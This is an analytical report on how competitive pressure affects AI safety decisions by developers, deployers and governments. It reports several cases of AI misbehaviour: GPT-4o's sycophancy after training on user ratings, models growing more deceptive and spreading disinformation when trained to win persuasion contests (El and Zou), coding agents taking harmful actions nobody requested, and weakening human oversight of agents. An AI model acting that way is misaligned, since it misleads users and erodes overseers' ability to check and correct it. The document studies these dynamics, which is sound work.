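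By that account, the trouble began in training. The model learns to favour answers that earn high scores, called reward signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone, but together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

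OpenAI then tested the update. It looked good in automated evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers, who try out a model by hand before launch, thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

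Managers therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease. They launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good.

Here OpenAI itself names the cause, even though doing so hurts its reputation somewhat. The cause is narrower than "commercial pressure", since the account mentions no investor or rival's launch. A charity that relied on the same measurements could have made the same mistake, because they recorded what pleased users in the short run and nothing recorded the harm. The case also shows the limits of waiting for better evidence inside the company, because millions of users revealed within days what the tests had missed. OpenAI could withdraw the update because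 it ran the model on its own computers. It could not have done so if it had published the model for anyone to download.

### Less time to test

A year earlier, OpenAI had squeezed its tests of the original GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date that its leaders had already set, according to a July 2024 report in The Washington Post. Staff were invited to the launch party before testers knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but a member of its preparedness team, which runs such tests, conceded that this had not been the best way to do it.

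The people who did the work blamed the rush on the date, so that cause is well supported. The leaders' reason for choosing the date is less clear. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The leaders may have wanted to upstage Google, or they may have been following an ordinary product plan.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups now had days to examine new models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had had six months. Some of those testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. One o3 tester said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and that it wanted o3 out faster because demand was higher.

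OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This answer has some merit. A program can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took a team a month, so six months of testing in 2023 and one week in 2025 are not directly comparable. But automation helps less with dangers that have no test yet, which testers find mostly by spending time with a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, supported part of the testers' account when it published its results on o3. It noted that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools.

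The tester's remark about demand is the only direct evidence of motive in that story, and the tester saw the schedule but may not have been in the meeting that set it. The evidence that the company shortened the schedule is stronger, because eight witnesses reported it and the company did not deny it.

An episode in December 2025 comes closer to isolating a rival's influence. Google released Gemini 3 in November to strong reviews. Altman then declared a "code red" inside OpenAI, postponing work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought the date forward because of the competition. The model came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped but was not why GPT-5.2 was coming out that week, since work on the model had gone on for months.

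If The Verge was right, the launch date moved after a rival's success, as the race models predict. That alone does not make it a case of escalation, because a team can gain two weeks by working weekends or dropping a feature, and The Verge's report did not establish that anyone cut a safety test.

By 2026, the length of testing before a public launch had become a less complete measure of safety. According to California's lawsuit, the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its experimental models. Longer testing would have reduced the danger only if the test environment had been secure.

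### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules about which risks to test for and what to do when a test reveals danger. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. All three have since added some provision for relaxing the rules if competitors do not follow similar ones.

Their shared reasoning concerns marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to the danger that already exists. Suppose a careless developer has released a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. A second developer that blocks the same ability in its own model prevents less harm, since the novice can use the first model, but it still bears the full cost in lost sales.

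| | When the clause applies | What the developer may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | A rival develops or releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk | It must confirm the facts, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival |
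| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Hold back from adopting its own | None in the clause |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3, February 2026) | Other developers do not take the same measures | Treat the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry | It still publishes safety goals and regular reports on risk |

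OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited of the three, and the only one that promises a public announcement when the change is made, so an overseer would at least know where to look. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and being "more protective than the rival" requires little when the rival is reckless. On an imaginary scale of safeguards from 0 to 10, a company at 8 could fall to 4 after a competitor launched at 3. Others could then point to the company at 4 to justify weakening their own safeguards. Each step would look small next to the danger already present, and the least careful developer would end up setting the level for all of them.

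Google DeepMind's wording is vaguer and gives outsiders less to check. It rests on the claim that some protections do little for society unless everyone adopts them. This is true of protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft if thieves can steal an equally good model from another developer, but less true of a safeguard that stops a company's own agents from damaging its customers' files.

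These clauses can also matter before anyone invokes them. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm commitment can persuade a rival to slow down. A promise that lapses when the rival speeds up is less likely to have that effect. But the grim trigger in RAND's repeated game is a conditional promise of this kind, and it can sustain caution there because each player can see what the other is doing and both start out cautious.

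### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond certain capability levels until it had matching safeguards, even if it had to pause while safety work caught up. It removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could hardly put the strictest security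 measures in place on its own.

According to TIME, Anthropic retains one conditional promise to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leading firm can lower the danger by pausing. But the promise would rarely require a delay in practice if the firms at the front of a close race could always doubt that they were ahead.

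By Anthropic's own account, then, competition was a cause of the change, and the company had little to gain by admitting it. Investors' influence is harder to establish. Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion less than two weeks earlier, but the timing is only suggestive, because a large company takes months to rewrite such a policy. Kaplan also denied that the company was giving in to the market.

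The old promise was also weaker than its reputation suggested. A footnote in versions from 2024 and 2025 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic was then to acknowledge the risk openly and press the US government to act. The 2026 change shifted the burden from Anthropic, which would have had to justify going on, to its critics, who now have to persuade it to stop.

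Those critics gathered on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited the February decision. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, along with people who want AI to advance faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

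The signatures show what the signers think, but the signers had no special insight into Anthropic's decisions. The company's own filing better supports the specific charge. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic tells investors that its core plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. The statement's label is harder to defend as a comparison, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had clauses that depended on rivals' actions before February, and a company that breaks a strict promise draws more anger than one that never made it.

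### What a charter can block

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation mostly permits its directors to delay a profitable model, rather than requiring them to. If shareholders sue over the delay, the board can cite its duty to balance shareholders' profits against other interests. A board that releases the same model can usually say that it balanced those interests too and reached a different answer, and the law protects informed decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest.

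Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2 million buys about 20,600 shares, so a modest fund could bring a case if it were willing to earn less on its own investment. Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the public-benefit duty, but the price rose 17% on the first day, so investors apparently did not expect the duty to cost them much.

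The Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mainly by choosing directors, which is a slow way to stop a launch. Under the rules in force before February 2026, Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the safety policy after consulting the trust. Neither body prevented the February 2026 change. Unlike the trustees, the founders and employees who can overrule them stand to gain from the company's growth. Anthropic will give employees special voting shares that carry no economic rights, but those employees commonly also hold ordinary equity.

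Under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained in October 2025, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, directors of the for-profit company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. On paper, these terms constrain releases more than anything in the public-benefit law does. But the committee can act only if it learns of a danger in time, and its part-time members will usually learn of it from the managers who want to launch.

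The only serious test of the OpenAI nonprofit's control came in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many of them stood to profit from a planned sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, but they were also loyal to Altman and angry at a decision that the board barely explained, so money is only a possible motive. The dispute was not over a launch, since a law firm's review later concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not prompted the dismissal. The episode still shows that a board with full legal authority can fail if the staff are willing to leave.

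### When developers have held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and declined to offer it to the public. It gave access to companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model from the public.

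Anthropic gave up sales of its best model when no rule forced it to, which is hard to reconcile with the view that competition always determines release decisions. But an overseer who had relied on the written policy could not have predicted the decision, and could not count on the company to repeat it. Anthropic's stated reason, the danger of cyberattacks, fits its choice of partners, which were organisations that defend software. A shortage of computing power would also explain a narrow release, but not that choice of partners. Safety was probably the main cause, with the lost sales partly offset by publicity and by what the partners paid.

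OpenAI's delay of its first open-weight model in years, one whose weights anyone can download, followed a similar course in the summer of 2025. Altman postponed it in June, and again in July to allow more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. It also published a study in which its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The study is better evidence that safety motivated the July delay than the announcement is, because it documents the kind of work Altman had asked for time to do. It is less clear that safety motivated the June delay, because Altman attributed it to an unexpected research result, and a developer may also delay a model to improve it.

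The Trump administration requested a staggered launch for GPT-5.6 in June 2026. This is a different kind of case, because a delay requested by a government is weak evidence of what the developer would have done otherwise.

Pausing the training of new models would be a larger step than holding back a finished one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models. He described staff who keep asking one another whether they should stop, though such doubts do not yet amount to restraint.

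Anthropic's accounts suggest that a pause might cost less at first than its computing contracts imply. By Kahn's figures, the company spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it stopped training, it could use some of the research machines to serve paying customers. This would work as long as customers were content with the existing models, and the third quarter suggests they may not stay content for long once a rival has something better.

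## How deployers come to give AI more authority than they have checked

Once a developer releases a model, each customer decides how much to let it do, and more businesses are making that decision. Among US companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks.

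### What a deployer learns from a good year

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to settle small claims after a clerk approves each decision. Dropping the clerk's approval would save $30,000 a month, starting immediately, but would add a 0.5% chance each month of a failure that does $10 million of harm, such as wrongly refusing thousands of claims. If the insurer bears 40% of that harm, its expected loss is $20,000 a month and its policyholders' is $30,000. On average, the insurer would gain $10,000 a month after counting the savings, while the insurer and its policyholders together would lose $20,000.

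This is the same conflict as in the release example, but the insurer also knows less than the developer did. It did not train the model, it usually can't examine the training data, and the developer may replace the model with a new version. So the insurer judges the agent largely by its record so far. At a monthly risk of 0.5%, the insurer has a 94% chance of getting through the first year without an incident. At 2.5%, which would cost the insurer itself $100,000 a month on average, the chance is still 74%.

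After a clean year, the insurer has saved $360,000 but learned little about which risk it is running. A manager may well take the record as a reason to let the agent settle larger claims.

### From suggestions to unattended work

The best evidence on how permissions widen comes from software development. A coding agent may start by suggesting changes that a programmer makes by hand. Next it makes the changes itself but asks before each action. The programmer then tires of approving some types of action and grants standing permission for them, and eventually lets the agent run without asking.

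Managers often push for the first of these steps. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that he expected everyone to use AI and that teams must show why AI could not do a job before asking for more people. Later that year Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had no good reason for missing his deadline to start using AI tools. Neither policy called for loosening an agent's permissions. But a manager can count the people who use a tool more easily than the accidents that a careful reviewer prevented.

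The effort of supervising AI pushes people to give it more authority. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that approval defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Among the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But about three quarters still looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine.

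Standing permissions can be much broader than they look. If a user lets an agent run any Python program, the agent can do almost anything the user can, because a program may contain any instruction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a standing rule for shell commands, which control the computer directly. Anthropic puts the share with rules allowing any such command at 5%, and the share with rules nearly as broad at 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

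*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links these habits to damage. Of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved approval requests that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user who approves it has not seen what is in the script. The reports cannot show how often agents cause damage, since people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

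Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review would not reveal that an agent had read a password file or sent data elsewhere while writing good code, and only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

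Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more problems and face more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

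The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were less careful than other respondents about six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as unreliable or ineligible, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Less is known about how permissions widen in lending, medicine or the military.

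### Whether a human approval is worth keeping

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

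An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews each action instead of the user approving it. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

Removing a human approval may therefore not always be escalation. If the human was catching one dangerous command in seven and the replacement catches eight in nine, the agent has gained autonomy, but the evidence of safety has also improved. By these figures, the automated check still lets through 11% of dangerous commands, compared with 86% for people, so an agent that attempted more than about eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode would do more damage than before. Such an increase is harder to rule out when the agent works unattended for longer.

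The testers were also working on the study's code rather than their own, so they had less to lose from a bad approval. Anthropic's evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task.

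Anthropic sells the agent and earns more when customers use it more. It also designed the check and ran the comparison. It advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A deployer that accepts the default relies on Anthropic's judgment of how much authority the agent should have in the deployer's business.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention. Relying on interruptions may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that is going wrong slowly. It helps less with an action such as deleting a database, which may finish before anyone can interrupt.

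### Why competing deployers may pay for safety

A deployer that pays for its own accidents has a reason to prevent them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes the main argument against the view that competition always makes AI less safe. In his model, one provider develops a general-purpose AI model, and several deployers compete for customers. His example is travel agencies that use a chatbot, which may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

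The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. It then bargains with each deployer over a fee. Each deployer may add safety training of its own, and finally they compete. Safety training here means collecting examples and training the model on them, and a deployer's cost of supplying one unit of its product is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the number of examples the deployer adds and n is the number the provider used. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's general examples suit the deployer's business less well. Accidents cost the deployer b per unit when safety training is at its minimum, and β sets how fast that cost falls as training increases. The remaining costs, a, are those that more safety training cannot remove.

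In the basic model, only deployers are penalized for accidents, through fines or lost reputation. This has some basis in practice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's attempt to blame the chatbot. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, so the publicity probably hurt the airline more.

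A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although they only move from one firm to another. Competing deployers therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that each deployer aims for about 53% more safety training than that level when there are five deployers, their products are fairly similar (a substitutability of 0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1) and β equals 1. With two deployers, the excess is about 15%.

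More competition does not always bring more safety, however. With the same numbers, going from two deployers to five lowers each one's target by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from making every sale safer. In a large enough market, the provider may make up the difference, since its work benefits every customer at once.

When the provider makes its model safer, all the deployers gain, but the provider recovers only the part of that gain it can win in bargaining over fees. If it captures half, charges a subscription, and ρ is 0.5, it will do only a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry, as long as the deployers are still adding training of their own. The deployers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit.

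In that case the shortfall makes safety more expensive but doesn't lower its final level, because each deployer adds training until it reaches its own target. This result depends on deployers knowing what accidents will cost them and how much training prevents accidents, and the insurer in the earlier example knew neither.

Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from deployers to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges deployers more to cover it. New liability can raise safety, but it may also reduce safety by making the whole business less profitable. A minimum safety standard never lowers investment in his model, but one that is too strict can lead firms not to use AI at all.

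The model applies only to lower-impact errors, which become steadily rarer as developers train on more examples. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes like those in the race models. His main measures of welfare also omit customer harm that firms do not pay for, so deployers could invest more than is best for the industry but still less than the public needs.

### When misleading people wins customers

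Tsoy's deployers lose money when their AI misbehaves, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when misbehaviour might make money. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the two models to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

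They tested the trained models on 1,024 new cases for each task. Another AI model checked every message for deception or harmful content. The instructions had told the writers to stay truthful. The results for text feedback were:

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
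| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation almost tripled while the model's win rate against its untrained self rose from an even 50% to 57.5%. In one post, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's posts on the same task also became more popular, but their disinformation fell by more than a quarter, so a model's posts could become more popular without spreading more disinformation.

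The paper's summary makes the trade-off look tighter than the detailed results do. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the rise from Qwen. Some of the percentage increases also start from a low base. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, from roughly nine sales pitches in 1,024 to 15, but it won almost no extra sales.

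El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of personal biographies. On average, misrepresentation and populism rose again, campaign disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. They also asked real people to choose between Llama's sales pitches, and people chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but not that deception was the reason. The simulated customers also could not return a product that did not match its description, as real customers can.

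The experiments still show how a deployer could make its AI more deceptive without deciding to. A marketing team that trains a model to increase sales will see the sales figures improve, but will notice false claims only if it checks for them. OpenAI's thumbs-up data similarly favoured flattery in GPT-4o. The model's provider may not stop such training either. OpenAI's systems blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on election content, but the pair found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

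### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI, a service on which people talk with AI characters, faced a conflict between keeping users engaged and protecting their welfare. It earned money from subscriptions and advertising, so it benefited when people came back often and talked for a long time. Many of its users were teenagers, and for a vulnerable teenager, such heavy use could be a sign of trouble.

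In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. She alleged that the company had designed the characters to seem human and keep children engaged, without adequate protections. Other families brought similar cases. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle several of them, so no court decided whether the service had caused the deaths.

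The company added protections as the pressure on it grew. It introduced a separate model for users under 18 in December 2024, and in October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended conversations for them. This is roughly what Tsoy's model predicts when accidents become more expensive for a deployer. The lawsuits may not be the only cause, since regulators and legislators were also interested in AI companions by then.

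Customers, on the other hand, had put little pressure on the company to change. A traveller who gets bad advice from a chatbot can book elsewhere next time, but a teenager growing dependent on an AI character may value it more as the harm increases. Competition for such users rewards the service that best holds their attention.

### What the largest companies disclose

Many large companies do not mention these risks to investors or the public, which may mean they do not understand them. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents, most collected in early 2026, from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They looked for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks in their earlier survey of experts. They found that 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none, and they estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% interval 54 to 70).

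Ninety-six of the top 100 deployed AI in their products or operations. Of those 96, 43% acknowledged that AI might discriminate, but only 6% mentioned that people might rely on it too much, and 4% that they might hand over too many decisions. Only one mentioned the risks that arise when several AI agents interact, for which the experts had held deployers most responsible. None of the top 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics, although the experts had ranked racing among the most severe risks.

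A company that says nothing about a risk is not necessarily careless, since it may manage the risk well and see no benefit in advertising it. The researchers may also have missed some documents, though they invited companies to correct the record. The sample leaves out unlisted developers, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, companies acknowledged more of the risks to which experts thought their industries were vulnerable, so their statements are somewhat informative.

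Companies disclose less about whether anyone has checked the AI before giving it more to do. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies reported some kind of safeguard but rarely explained which risk it was meant to reduce. An insurer could truthfully report that it has a responsible AI policy in the same year it stops having a clerk approve its AI agent's decisions.

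## Why governments push for speed while also acting as overseers

A government that stops checking its AI agent's decisions may have written the rules it operates under, whereas an insurer that stops checking still answers to a regulator. The government may also have strategic reasons to want the agent working sooner.

### Four roles that conflict

Governments compete with other states, buy AI for their own use, promote their domestic AI industry and regulate it. One government often holds all four roles at once, and any two of them can conflict:

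| Roles | Example of a conflict |
|---|---|
| Rival and buyer | The military buys a system before testers have finished, because another country may field one first |
| Rival and promoter | Blocking chip exports slows a foreign rival but costs domestic chipmakers sales |
| Rival and regulator | Officials drop a safety rule because it would slow domestic developers but not foreign ones |
| Buyer and promoter | An agency keeps paying for a weak domestic product to help the company that makes it |
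| Buyer and regulator | A regulator hesitates to penalise a company whose model the military depends on |
| Promoter and regulator | The agency that wants an industry to grow also decides whether its products are safe |

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known example of the last conflict. A 1954 law required it both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency cooling water failed to reach a small model of a reactor core. The commission issued stricter interim rules, but at hearings that began in 1972, researchers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were adequate. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

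Separating the two jobs may make a safety regulator too cautious, because people blame it for accidents but seldom for the benefits they lose to delay. Supporters of nuclear power often make this criticism of the newer commission. Separation also does little about rivalry between states, because the same president or prime minister usually directs the military and appoints the regulators.

### Whether a country must loosen its rules to win

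The case for looser oversight is strongest when a rival would build the same systems anyway and take less care. A country's safety rules bind only the developers within its reach, so slowing them would leave much of the danger in place and could leave the strongest AI with less careful developers. In RAND's race model, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. A country that won could add precautions later and press others to adopt them, influence it might not have if it lost.

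*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) documents how widely American politicians and companies use this argument. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without "European-style regulations". Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that such laws could undermine national security. Developers would gain from lighter rules whether or not the argument is right, so their support is weak evidence for it.

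*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a second argument for speed. Kreps argues that the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states can easily misjudge one another's progress, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten it. Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being transparent, but a state that fears losing has reason to hide what it is doing.

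In reply, Abiri accepts that countries are competing and asks whether looser rules would make them more secure. Looser rules would do so only if the resulting lead lasted, and he notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But comparisons of public models leave out the stronger models that developers have not released, and even a lead of a few months could matter if AI were rapidly speeding up AI research.

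Rules would also have to slow developers substantially. Abiri thinks good rules often help developers by reducing uncertainty, and he cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This comparison fits some AI rules better than others. A duty to report accidents takes little of a developer's time, but a rule requiring three more months of testing can delay a release by that long.

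Finally, the extra speed would have to add more security than the missing rules took away. Abiri's reply is most persuasive here. A developer with weak security makes its models easier to steal, so a rival country may benefit from its progress. If a government stops screening orders for synthetic DNA or testing models for dangerous abilities, small groups may find it easier to make biological weapons, and being ahead of China would not protect anyone from those weapons. Each country that drops its safeguards also gives the others a reason to drop theirs.

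So even a country that cares only about winning benefits from some rules, such as those that protect models from theft. A long pause that binds only one side is much harder to defend to such a country, and Abiri's reply gives it little reason to adopt one alone.

### Incentives in China and Europe

China's leaders describe AI in similar terms, although outsiders have to infer their motives from speeches and rule changes. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and software, while also warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Abiri reports that in 2023 China dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept security assessments and strict rules on content. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. The rules that remained suggest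 that the government is least willing to loosen oversight where AI might threaten its political control.

The European Commission both promotes and regulates AI. In April 2025 it published a plan to make Europe a global leader in AI. In November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The missing standards are a good reason for a delay, but European companies were also complaining that regulation held them back, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The act does not cover AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where the pressure to keep up with rivals is probably strongest.

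### The danger just after a capability appears

Military AI may be most dangerous soon after it first works. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reported this view in a 2018 RAND paper based on workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security. A new system for tracking an enemy's mobile missile launchers might work well enough to frighten the enemy but not well enough for its owner to rely on. During this "break-in period", mistakes and misunderstandings are relatively likely. With time, engineers improve the system or learn its limits, and it may eventually make fewer errors than people.

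*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), uses a mathematical model to explore why rivals might not wait that long. In the model, two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of it. A more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

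Suppose that deploying a system today carries a 4% risk of disaster, and that another year of work would reduce this to 1%. Suppose also that a rival has a 20% chance of deploying its own system during that year. Waiting cuts the risk of disaster by three percentage points but adds a 20-point risk that the rival gets there first, so it is worthwhile only if the state considers being overtaken less than 15% as bad as the disaster. The state is less likely to take that view the more hostile the two states are.

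Safety research can backfire for a similar reason. If researchers cut today's risk from 4% to 2%, but the risk after a year of work is still 1%, the threshold for deploying now falls from 15% to 5%. A state that considers being overtaken 10% as bad as the disaster would previously have waited and taken a 1% risk, but now it deploys at once and takes a 2% risk. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, further improvements eventually make everyone safer, and this starts at a lower level of safety when the states are more hostile.

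The model also implies that keeping a hostile rival just behind could create more shared risk than letting it catch up. A state that is far behind has little to gain by cutting corners, but a hostile state that is only slightly behind may gamble. However, real governments often do not know how far behind they are.

### How the Pentagon weighs speed against safety

The US military has officially chosen to prioritize speed in AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He told senior officials that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the aims people intend. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk, so officials cannot tell from the strategy how much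 imperfection to accept, or for which uses.

Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also ordered officials to remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. The department's main directive on autonomous weapons is policy, not statute, so the board's power could extend to it.

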